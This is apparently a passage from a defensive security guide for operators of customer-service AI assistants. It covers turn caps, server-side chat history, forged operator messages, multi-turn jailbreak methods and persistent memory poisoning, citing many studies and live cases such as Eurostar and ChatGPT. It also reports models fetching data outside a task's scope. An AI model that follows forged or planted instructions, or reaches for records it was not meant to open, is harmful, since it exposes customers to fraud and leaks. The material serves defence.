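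Early mistakes also tend to persist. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or piece by piece, and performance was on average 39% lower piece by piece. The models guessed at missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers. In Şenol's *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of a set of arithmetic problems when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies. Removing the replies also shortens the context, which may explain part of the difference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than losing ability. If they are right, asking the customer to confirm the request may help more than cutting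 the conversation short.

Some results go against the trend. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o kept track of all 12 test facts for at least 140 turns and a DeepSeek model did so for 200, with the original instructions in the context throughout. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far models drift from their usual manner in long coding sessions. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly. In tests added in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drifted most and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted at all. Because models differ this much, an operator has to measure its own assistant, for instance by sending the same test requests at turns 1, 10, 20 and 30 of otherwise ordinary conversations.

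Long inputs can degrade filters more than they degrade models. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 filters on unsafe text surrounded by increasing amounts of harmless text. WildGuard caught 86% of the unsafe texts when the whole input was about 250 tokens long, 14% at 4,000 tokens and 0.1% at 32,000. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's detection rate fell only from 84% to 69%. This matters for any operator whose filter reads each reply together with the conversation so far, because the filter's input grows with every turn.

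### Attacks that build up over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads a request over several messages. Each message may look harmless, but together they lead the model to do something it would have refused if asked directly. Most measurements of these attacks concern jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, but a customer can use the same gradual approach to seek a refund that the rules forbid.

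Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for the network company Cisco, using attacks made in a single message and attacks spread over a conversation (multi-turn attacks). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), single-message attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so an operator who chooses a model by its single-message score may choose badly. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports a sample of just over 1,400 conversations. That is roughly 95 per model, which is too few to separate models with similar scores. An earlier study of eight open models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to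 ten times as often as single-message attacks.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed three open models for much longer. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, and a classifier judged every reply. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. The simulated user's messages became milder over time while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, which suggests that earlier concessions in the history are part of the cause. However, Salmani and Lewis point out that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim, and they tried only two requests. In an August 2025 post quoted by AllMind AI, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions".

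But many attacks don't need a long conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often with more turns, but even its longest attacks had only six. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small test with five conversations per model, two attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with the first message. The attacker succeeded by changing approach after a refusal in only one case.

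*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a turn cap. It tested five published attacks with up to 50 messages and each attack's usual restarts, then again with at most ten messages and no restarts. The table shows the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, counting only successes on which three judges agreed.

| Attack method | Up to 50 messages | Ten messages, no restarts |
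|---|---|---|
| Crescendo: steers a harmless conversation step by step | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| XTeaming: plans several strategies and changes when one fails | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker: approaches the subject through a series of related figures | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Chain of Attack: moves closer in stages and backs up after a failure | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door: starts with small requests and enlarges them | 12.0% | 7.6% |

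Zhang and colleagues changed the length and the restarts together, so their test can't separate the two effects. In their broader comparison, the attacks that depend on starting over or backing up lost the most effectiveness. Crescendo lost almost none, because it doesn't need ten messages. Salmani and Lewis note that an automated version of Crescendo succeeds on most tasks in fewer than five turns. A cap low enough to stop it would also cut off many customers.

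### Repeated attempts and free sessions

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. A ten-turn cap therefore limits the attacker to a 9.6% chance in any one session, but ten sessions bring the chance back to 63%. If a new session takes one click, the attacker needs nine extra clicks to run all ten.

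A limit on attempts has to be tied to something the attacker cannot easily replace. Clearing a browser's cookies takes seconds, and getting a new email address takes a minute or so. Internet addresses are also easy to change, and a limit on each address restricts honest customers who share one, such as everyone in an office. The invented bank can tie the limit to a customer's account, because its assistant works only after login and opening another account requires another identity check. The furniture shop's anonymous chat has no comparable way to identify a visitor. The shop should therefore give anonymous visitors only public information, and keep orders and refunds for customers who have logged in.

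Even a well-attached quota only slows the attacker down. If the bank allows 60 messages a day per account, someone whose attempts each succeed 1% of the time still has a 45% chance on the first day. The benefit is that the attacker has to stay in view. At 60 messages a day, the roughly 500 attempts estimated earlier for getting past the bank's filter take more than eight days and set off over 50 alarms a day from one named account, so the bank has time to step in. Without a quota, a program could finish the same search in an afternoon. During an audit, the security firm Quarkslab was able to send large numbers of prompts to an assistant and study its reactions because nothing limited usage. (An attacker may also hold many accounts, and linking those is a job for monitoring.)

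Real attempts, like the bank's test attacks, are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If one idea in a hundred always works and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats a single idea a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, while the formula gives 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance than the formula gives, because *p* rises over successive attempts.

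Attempts within one session also affect each other. Salmani and Lewis found a different share of safe replies at the sixth turn than at the first. A turn cap therefore has an effect that the formula leaves out. Clearing the history returns the model to its state at the first message, which helps even when attackers can easily start new sessions. This is the best argument for a turn cap, but it applies only to attacks that need more turns than the cap allows.

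### Setting the limits from real conversations

The best-known turn cap is the one Microsoft placed on the chat version of its Bing search engine. On 17 February 2023, after reports of strange replies in long conversations, the company limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, very long sessions could confuse the model, the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later Microsoft raised the caps to 6 and 60 (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). The caps were meant to stop odd replies, not attacks, but an operator can choose a cap the same way, by checking how long real conversations last and setting a limit that few of them reach.

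The invented bank's conversations average six customer messages. Suppose a customer has a one in six chance of being finished after each message. The share of conversations that run past *n* messages is then (5/6)ⁿ.

| Cap on turns | Conversations interrupted | Customers affected per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 40,200 |
| 10 | 16% | 16,200 |
| 20 | 2.6% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 420 |
| 40 | 0.07% | 70 |

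A cap of 30 looks reasonable here. Real conversations may well include more very long ones than this simple rule predicts, so the bank should use its own records, separated by subject, since a disputed payment takes longer than a question about a balance. It has to collect these figures before the cap starts, or leave a small random share of low-risk conversations uncapped, because capped conversations don't show how long customers would otherwise have continued. A lower cap can be enough for an assistant with one narrow purpose. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot that works through a fixed series of phases in at most 18 turns and gives the model only the instructions for the current phase.

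The bank can set the token limit for a typed message just above the longest ones that customers normally write, and send anything longer through the upload route, where a filter trained on documents checks it. The limit for the whole session depends more on the filter than on the customers. If a turn takes 200 tokens, 20 turns make 4,000, the length at which WildGuard missed 86% of unsafe texts. An operator with such a filter would have to check the conversation in overlapping pieces, choose another filter or clear the history sooner. A limit also reduces cost, because the application sends the history back to the model at every turn. At 200 tokens a turn, the model reads a total of 11,000 tokens over 10 turns and 93,000 over 30.

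When a conversation's history grows too long, some applications drop the oldest text. The operator's instructions are usually the oldest, so the application must always keep them. Otherwise an attacker could push them out by pasting in a few long documents.

The idle timeout can be chosen by measuring the gaps between one message and the next. If 99% of gaps at the bank are under eight minutes, a ten-minute timeout will interrupt few people. The timeout protects a customer who leaves a phone on a café table, but it does not stop an attacker at the keyboard, who can keep the session open by sending a message every nine minutes.

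The absolute timeout covers that case, and the bank can set it based on the total duration of conversations. It also limits how long a thief can use a stolen login. In August 2025, researchers showed that they could steal session cookies from Lenovo's customer service chatbot by combining prompt injection with the unsafe display of replies, according to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). A session cookie is a small piece of data that shows a website who has logged in. If it expires after an hour, a thief can use it for an hour at most. Neither timeout has to erase the customer's work, because the bank can ask for a fingerprint or password and then resume the same conversation.

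Two open sessions per account are enough for someone who moves from a phone to a laptop. An operator can set the daily session limit and usage quota just above what 99.9% of customers use. The quota should count tokens as well as messages, or an attacker can pack many attempts into one long message. It should also count each time a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new answer, because each is another attempt. An edit can also remove the model's refusal from the history.

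### Keeping the record on the server

All these limits depend on an accurate record of the conversation. Some applications leave the history in the customer's browser, which sends it back with each new message. An attacker can edit this history to delete a refusal, reset the count of turns, invent an earlier reply in which the assistant agreed to help, or add a message labelled as coming from the operator.

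Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found this weakness in many chatbot plugins, the ready-made chat programs that website owners install. *Wild Chatbots*, a preliminary poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reported that 8 of 20 plugins, used by over 1,500 websites, failed to verify the chat history. The full study, *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), covered 17 plugins on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 websites, had the same flaw. Seven of those eight accepted messages forged to look like the operator's, as well as forged replies.

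Kaya and colleagues asked assistants on 300 live websites running the most popular plugin for their instructions. The request worked 1% of the time on its own and 56% of the time with a forged operator message added. They also tried to make a simulated shop assistant, run on five OpenAI models with loosely written instructions, write unrelated program code. The assistant never did so when the attack came as a customer's message, but did so in 49 of 50 attempts when it came as an operator's message. When the instructions explicitly prohibited coding, the forged message still worked in 12 of 50 attempts.

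These models are now old, but better training is unlikely to fix the problem. A forged message is labeled as coming from the operator, so a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will obey it. The website's owner would probably not notice the attack, since none of the affected plugins showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard.

Kaya and colleagues notified the eight plugin makers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected websites, had moved its conversation history to the server. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, and added a warning to its logs. When the study was published, most of the others had not replied or had done nothing.

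Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, had a similar flaw in a better-protected assistant. Its filter checked messages and gave those that passed a cryptographic signature, a code that only the server could produce. The browser sent the whole history back at every turn, but the server checked only the latest message's signature. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners sent a harmless latest message with altered earlier ones, and the model accepted them all. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reported that this revealed the model's name and the operator's instructions. Donald also got the assistant to return web code that ran in the chat window, and found that the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

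One could fairly object that none of this did real harm. The code ran only in Donald's own browser, Donald did not try to reach other customers' conversations, and many companies now publish their assistants' instructions anyway. Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. The flaw was minor when judged by what an attacker could do with the assistant's powers.

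The objection is right about the damage but overlooks that the flaw made the filter worthless, because an attacker could bypass it every time, whatever its detection rate. It also overlooks that an assistant's powers tend to grow. The most popular plugin in the university study gained tools in February 2025, and by April at least 144 of the websites using it had turned some on. An operator who adds bookings to a help chatbot may not think to recheck how it stores messages. Eurostar fixed the reported flaws before Pen Test Partners published them in December 2025, though SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) notes that it is unclear exactly what changed.

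The simplest remedy is for the browser to send only the new message and a session identifier. The server keeps the history, adds the new message to it, and labels that message as the customer's, whatever label came with it. On every request, the server also checks that the session belongs to the logged-in account. The identifier should be long and random, but the check is still necessary because identifiers leak through logs and shared links.

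Some designs have to leave the history in the browser, and Kaya and colleagues suggest signing the messages in that case. Signing each text alone isn't enough. If *k* is a secret key held by the server, *s* the session, *i* the position of a message in it, *r*ᵢ the sender's role and *m*ᵢ the text, the server can compute

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*; *s*, *i*, *r*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where MAC is a standard function whose result nobody can forge without the key. Including *s* prevents an attacker from copying a signed message out of another session. The position and the previous code *t*ᵢ₋₁ prevent reordering and deletion in the middle, and *r*ᵢ prevents relabelling a customer's message as the operator's. The server must check every code at every turn, which is the step Eurostar's server left out.

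This still leaves a gap. An attacker can send back an older version of the history, from just before a refusal, and all its codes will be valid. Chain of Attack works by backing up in this way after a failure. To prevent it, the server has to remember at least the latest position in each session, and once it stores that much it may as well store the conversation. (How long it should keep the record after the session ends is a separate matter.)

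### Customers with long problems

Customers who reach a cap seldom have trivial questions. At the bank, they might be fraud victims with a dozen payments to dispute, people settling a dead parent's accounts, or people who write slowly in a second language. Before interrupting them, the bank can try to keep the conversation working for longer by having the application repeat the operator's instructions after the latest message. This often brings compliance back to between 90% and 100%, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Canaverde and colleagues found that new rules also restored accuracy to its first-turn level, although it then declined faster than before. Repetition doesn't remove hostile text already in the history, so the bank eventually has to clear it.

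A hard stop is the easiest way to limit a conversation's length, and Microsoft chose it for Bing. It removes everything an attacker has built up, but the customer has to start again. This matters less for a simple problem, since models do better when they get all the information at once. But a customer who has spent half an hour going through disputed payments may give up on the assistant.

The alternative is a fresh session that starts from a summary. In Şenol's second experiment, models kept track of budgets and stock over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, while a summary of the current state at every turn kept it 52 to 59 percentage points higher. But a separate program wrote those summaries without errors, so the result is an upper bound on what summaries could achieve. When the small model in *StateWise* had to list the rules in force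 itself, it got the list right 0.3% of the time and behaved worse than with no list. A larger model would surely do better, but the bank doesn't need to rely on a model for facts already in its own systems.

A summary can also carry an injection forward. Suppose a payment note contains an instruction to recommend a certain website, and a model then summarises the conversation. The summary may include the recommendation as though it were a fact about the case, without showing that it came from a stranger. If the application then places the summary among the operator's instructions, the recommendation gains the operator's authority.

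The bank can avoid most of this by having ordinary code build the summary from fixed fields, such as the case number, the disputed payments, the forms already sent and the question still open. The code takes each value from the bank's database or from a fixed list. If the summary must include a sentence of free text, the code adds it as untrusted data. The application then shows the summary to the customer, who can correct a wrong payment before the conversation continues. The customer's approval doesn't prove anything the customer might want to fake, so a statement such as "identity confirmed" or "refund agreed" must come from the server's records.

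When a conversation resets, the application should clear the text but keep its record of alarms and restrictions. If it has counted three alarms or withdrawn the payment tool, it has to store that information outside the model's context and apply it to the new session. Otherwise an attacker could clear the alarm count or regain the tool by continuing the conversation until it reaches the length limit.

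Handing over to a person suits problems the assistant has failed to solve, but whether the bank can afford it depends on the cap. If each handover takes ten minutes, a cap of 30 turns creates about 70 hours of work a day, or nine full shifts, while a cap of 10 creates about 2,700 hours. The bank could refresh the session from a summary at turn 20, which most customers needn't notice, and offer a member of staff at turn 30. The employee should see the summary first and the full conversation below it as plain text, with strangers' words marked, because a planted message can mislead a tired employee too.

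## Limiting what the assistant remembers between conversations

Clearing a conversation's history doesn't remove hostile text that the application has already copied elsewhere. Many assistants deliberately save text from conversations as persistent memory so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. An instruction planted in that memory can take effect weeks later, even if the attacker is no longer involved.

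### The stores that outlive a session

| Store | What it holds | Who can get text into it | Whose later conversations it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved customer facts | Short entries, such as a preferred way of being contacted | The customer and anyone whose text the model read | That customer's |
| Conversation summaries | The model's account of each chat | The customer and anyone whose text the model read | That customer's |
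| Searchable past chats | Transcripts, from which the application retrieves relevant passages | The customer and anyone whose text the model read | That customer's |
| Shared knowledge base | Help pages, policies, product details | Staff, and customers too if the application adds material from chats | Every customer's |
| Cached results | Earlier answers kept for reuse | Anyone who asks a question | Those of anyone who asks something similar |

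A knowledge base is fairly safe as long as it stays fixed. In the usual design, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), the sources are known in advance and few people can write to it. *SMSR* (2026) contrasts this with an assistant's own memory, which gains entries from almost every interaction. This makes the memory useful but also lets attackers write to it. An operator can unknowingly give a knowledge base the same weakness. If the invented bank let a program turn resolved chats into help articles, any customer could influence what the assistant tells everyone else. If 1% of its 100,000 daily conversations touched on the subject of a poisoned article, the assistant would read that article 1,000 times a day.

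Caches can also spread an attack from one customer to another. To save money, some applications reuse an earlier answer when a new question means roughly the same thing. They turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and treat two questions as equivalent if their lists are close enough. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes how an attacker can write a question whose numbers are close to those of another customer's question even though it calls for a very different answer. The other customer then receives the answer cached for the attacker's question. *LaCache* (2026) proposes also comparing the first few tokens of the two answers before reusing the old one. The bank can avoid the problem by caching only staff-written answers to public questions.

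### How one injection keeps working

An attack can carry over from one session to another only if the application stores the planted text and later recalls it, and the model then acts on it.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways text gets stored. The model may save something because text it read contained a command to do so, or because the operator's instructions are to keep whatever seems useful. The application may condense a long conversation into a summary. Some assistants also write up a completed task as a procedure to reuse. Only the first requires a command, since the other three can store a false statement that merely looks worth keeping.

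Many applications search the assistant's memory for the entries closest in meaning to the customer's new question. An attacker can therefore word an entry to resemble questions that the customer will probably ask. Other applications load every stored entry at the start of each session, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the customer's questions.

### What experiments on assistants with memory found

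In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant. The researchers paired documents such as news articles and legal filings with false memories about the user, 700 pairs in all. When the models managed their own memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of the false memories meant to change later actions, such as where to upload files, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

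The group then started new conversations without the document. A separate model chose which memories to recall, and it picked the false one for at least 90% of related questions but at most 18% of unrelated ones. With all the steps combined, attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and attacks on actions succeeded in 3% to 66%. The low recall rate for unrelated questions is less reassuring for a bank's assistant than for a general-purpose one, because a bank's customers keep asking about the same few subjects.

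Attackers can also plant text in an assistant's memory by email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to office assistants built on five memory designs and four models. The assistants stored about 98% of the planted texts and acted on about 60%. However, their memories held only five simulated working days, and the amount already in memory matters a great deal.

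Researchers showed this when they retested an attack on shared memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker was an ordinary user who could only ask questions, and that the system saved everyone's questions and answers as examples for answering later questions. The attacker asked a medical assistant about one patient and added a false explanation that the records had moved to another patient's file. The attacker then repeated the question with less and less of the explanation, until the memory held normal-looking questions answered with the wrong patient's data. Across several kinds of assistant, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record worked, and 76.8% of the attacks succeeded.

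In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only about 7% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient. The legitimate records were closer to the victim's question, so they displaced the planted ones in retrieval. Success rose to 38% when the application retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker asked four preparatory questions instead of two. The test used one pair of patients and an old, small model, so the exact rates mean little, but retrieving fewer records is an easy precaution.

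*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a larger test on a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The test added one hostile passage to one tool result, then let the assistant continue with ordinary tasks, including banking. In the simplest setting, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems it used. After an automated attacker tuned the passage to each system, the range was 9% to 46%. In a harder setting, with mixed tasks and about 50 earlier harmless conversations in memory, the range was 0% to 5.3%.

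Even a rate of 5.3% matters, because a stored passage has another chance to work in every session. In the memory system with that rate, the attack worked at least once in 45% of runs. The results also suggest that new customers are at more risk than those with a long history.

An assistant's design seems to matter about as much as the model it runs on. Dash and colleagues ran two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted instructions, and 17% of those affected a later session. HERMES stored 67%, and 65% of those affected a later session. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search.

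### Demonstrations on live products and cases in real use

In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described an attack on ChatGPT that started with a comment under a blog post. ChatGPT passes web pages to a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, that has no access to the user's memories. The comment made SearchGPT end its summary with instructions. ChatGPT read the summary as part of its own conversation and followed the instructions by saving a memory that directed it to include private information in every reply. Tenable had also found a way around ChatGPT's check on links, so each later reply, in any conversation, could send some of that information to the attacker.

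Researchers at the security company Tenable confirmed that several of their attacks still worked on GPT-5, but they showed the memory attack only on the older GPT-4o. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws. The memory attack is still relevant to the dual-model design, because isolating the model that reads untrusted text achieves little if the main model then reads that model's output and treats it as trusted.

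Pulipaka and colleagues took a sample of their attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and the Chinese assistant Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the attacks carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the sample included only attacks that had already worked.

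Companies were already trying something similar for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that tried to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts were in links sent by email and came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, all of them legitimate businesses. Websites hid such prompts behind buttons that offered to summarize the page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. Free software for making the buttons was available.

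Microsoft counted attempts, and it reports that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour on its own assistant, Copilot. The commercial motive is still clear, and a criminal could use the same buttons. An operator whose assistant accepts text from a link should require the customer to press "send" and should not save memories from that message.

### Deciding what to store and who may write it

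Many customer-facing assistants need no memory of their own. The invented bank already has its customers' names, accounts, payments and cases in databases, and the application can look these up in each session. Memory is worth having only for information that no existing system holds and that customers would otherwise have to repeat. The bank could test whether it needs memory by running the assistant without it for a month and counting how often customers had to explain something again.

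Ordinary code should store whatever remains in fixed fields, as in the summaries for long conversations, and the model should have no tool for saving free text. For example, a field that accepts only one of twelve languages cannot hold an instruction.

The alternative is to let a model decide which memories are safe, but several groups have found this unreliable. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each candidate memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their system rejected all 23 candidates, which made the memory useless. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, and 54 of those contained planted instructions. According to *MemPoison* (2026), checks made when a memory is saved also become much less reliable when the attack goes beyond planting a bad entry, for example by spreading the malicious content over several entries.

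Ordinary injection filters offer only partial protection because a planted memory can read like a plain fact. The best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks containing obvious commands but only 43% of the rest. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for injections in their planted texts, it flagged 85% of the blunt ones but only 6% of those that politely stated something false.

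Torres and colleagues did better with a stricter procedure that scored each candidate memory on seven points, including its source and the harm it could do, and screened memories again when they were recalled. Average attack success fell below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on the fourth, a small Llama model, with little loss of usefulness. But they didn't test attackers who knew about the procedure. Pulipaka and colleagues tested such attackers against a different defence, carefully tuned instructions not to save memories from documents. These instructions cut the rate for false preferences on the model behind Kimi to 6.2%, but an adapted attack brought it back up to 64.6%.

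### One payment note at two banks

For example, a stranger might send a bank customer a penny with a note that gives the stranger's own telephone number as the bank's new line for disputing payments. A filter that removes outside links would miss the number. When the customer asks the assistant about recent payments, the application puts the note into the context. Under one approach, the bank keeps free-text summaries of conversations, while under the other it keeps only a preferred language and an open case number.

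| Moment | Free-text summaries | Two fixed fields |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first conversation | The model writes a summary that mentions the new number for disputes | Code saves the language from the customer's settings and finds no open case |
| What remains | A sentence that looks like the bank's own information, with no sign of the stranger | "English", and an empty case field |
| Three weeks later, the customer asks about an unfamiliar charge | The application loads the summary, and the assistant gives out the stranger's number | The assistant explains the bank's usual procedure and opens a case |
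| End of the second conversation | The new summary repeats the number | Code saves the case number |

Fixed fields keep the number out of later conversations, but they don't protect the first one, in which both assistants read the note and either might repeat the number immediately. If the bank had unwisely given the model a tool for changing the language, the note could at worst make the assistant reply in Finnish in later sessions until the customer changed it back. The note couldn't substitute another person's case, because the code checks that the case belongs to the logged-in customer.

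Free text can still reach the model in two ways. The note stays in the transaction history, which is itself a kind of memory, and returns to the context when a customer asks about older payments. The case number also leads to a case record, which may contain comments typed by customers or copied from payments. The application should pass the model only the record's status, dates and next step, and display any comments separately for the customer.

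The second bank's assistant won't know that the customer was upset last time or prefers short answers. This seems a small loss for a bank, because the case system holds what matters about an open problem, and the bank can add a field for any common need, such as avoiding phone calls with a customer who is hard of hearing. A tutoring or coaching service would lose more, since remembering what people said is much of what it sells. It will probably have to keep free text and rely more on the controls that follow.

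### Sources, confirmation and expiry

Every stored entry should carry a record of who supplied the text, in which session and on what date, and which earlier entries it draws on. The application has to keep this record because models are bad at telling which text in their context a statement came from. A summary should have the same trust level as the conversation it summarizes. In the example, the payment note would have lowered that level to the one given to a stranger's words.

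Asking the customer to confirm a new memory can help if the application writes the request itself, as with payments, and shows the exact text and its source. A "yes" typed into the chat isn't enough. Dash and colleagues tested a class of attack in which the planted text tells the assistant to treat a common affirmative reply from the customer as permission to save. OpenClaw stored the memory in 68% of these cases and HERMES in 76%.

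Expiry limits the number of conversations a planted entry can affect. Suppose an entry has a 5% chance of working in each conversation, and the customer uses the assistant once a month. The chance that it works at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the entry expires after three months, the chance is about 14%. The bank can set a different period for each field. A case number should expire when the case closes, while a language preference can stay for years because a wrong one does little harm.

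Two mistakes can make expiry useless. If the application postpones an entry's expiry date each time it recalls the entry, a planted memory that keeps getting used never expires. And if each new summary draws on the last one but gets a new date, the stranger's telephone number can survive for years by being copied from one summary to the next. Each summary should keep the expiry date of the oldest entry it draws on.

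### Keeping customers' memories apart

ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). Mem0, a widely used memory service, keeps everyone's memories in the same physical storage and separates them with a filter on the user's identifier. The filter works as long as every method of reading the data applies it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a gap, since closed, in a live service called MemClaw, where fetching an entry directly by its identifier bypassed one of the limits on who could read it. An operator can prevent this kind of mistake by giving each customer's data its own encryption key or index, though that costs more to run.

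The model should never choose whose memory to open. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested the common design in which a tool accepts a customer identifier from the model and checks it against the caller's permissions. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible reason to look elsewhere, it requested data outside the task's scope 26 times, and the tool returned the data every time. The check worked correctly, but it couldn't identify which of the permitted records the task required. This is a problem wherever one login covers several accounts, as an accountant's might. Baig and colleagues have the tool take the identifier from a verified credential instead of from the model, much as the bank's tool for fetching transactions takes the account number from the login.

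Storing each customer's memory separately keeps one customer's conversations from affecting another's. It does not stop the payment note, which enters the victim's memory through the victim's own account.

### Recalling, deleting and rolling back

Some assistants put memories in the system prompt, where the operator's instructions go. Tenable found that ChatGPT appended memories there, and HERMES does the same. A stranger's sentence stored as a memory then has the same authority as the operator's instructions, as it would in a summary placed there. The application should instead label recalled text as data and filter it again. If any of that text came from a stranger, the application should also stop the model from making payments, as it would if the model had just read the original note.

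Customers should be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored about them. Few will look unless something seems wrong, so the bank can't rely on them to find attacks. But a customer's report of a strange entry may be the first warning of an attack that has reached thousands of other customers.

Deleting the entry that first contained the attack may not be enough. An assistant that recalls a planted instruction and acts on it may save a record of what it did, which creates a second copy in different words that a search for the original wording could miss. Yang and colleagues found that, in one memory system under the tuned attack, 63% of the later sessions that recalled planted material recalled at least one of these reworded copies.

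If each entry's source record lists the earlier entries that were in the context when the application wrote it, the bank can delete the planted entry and every entry that descends from it. Without such records, the bank has to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack and lose every legitimate entry made since. If the memory holds only two fixed fields, the bank can recalculate them from its own systems. For a shared knowledge base, staff should review changes before publishing them and keep the old versions. After restoring an earlier version, they also have to empty the cache, or the assistant will keep giving answers based on the poisoned version.

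### Keeping logs without feeding them to the model

Short retention seems to conflict with the needs of investigators. Six months after the penny payment arrived, a customer may complain that the assistant gave out a fraudster's telephone number. Staff will want to know exactly what the assistant read and wrote, but a careful bank will already have deleted the summary, if it ever kept one.

The bank can mostly resolve this conflict by storing logs and memory separately. Memory holds text that the application can put back into the model's context, while logs are records for people to read. The application's service account can write to the log but not read it, so no instruction from a customer or a payment note can bring logged text back to the model. Each store then has its own retention period, so the bank might delete a summary from memory after 30 days but keep the transcript in the log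 for as long as disputes usually take to surface. Stolen logs would expose private conversations, so logs also need a deletion date and a short list of people who can read them.

For memory, the log should include decisions as well as conversations. Sunil and colleagues recorded the question behind each candidate entry, its trust score, the result of every check and the reasons for a rejection. That log is how they could discover that Gemini had given perfect scores to 54 planted instructions. An operator would also want to know which entries the application recalled in each session, so that after an attack it can find the customers who received a poisoned answer. (What else a log needs for monitoring is a separate subject.)

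If the model can search past chats, the chat log becomes a form of memory. Customers who want to look up what the assistant told them last month can instead read the transcript on a separate page, which the application displays without passing the text through the model. Investigators may also want to use a language model, because it can summarise thousands of transcripts in minutes. Any hostile text in the transcripts then enters that model's context, so the model should have no tools and no memory, and staff should check its findings against the transcripts before acting on them.

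## Detecting unusual usage and responding to it

The logs that staff use to investigate old complaints can also reveal an attack in progress. A filter checks one text, or at most one conversation, while usage monitoring compares the activity of a session, an account or a group of accounts with an established baseline. Monitoring can therefore raise an alarm even when each message looks harmless.

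### Patterns that no single message contains

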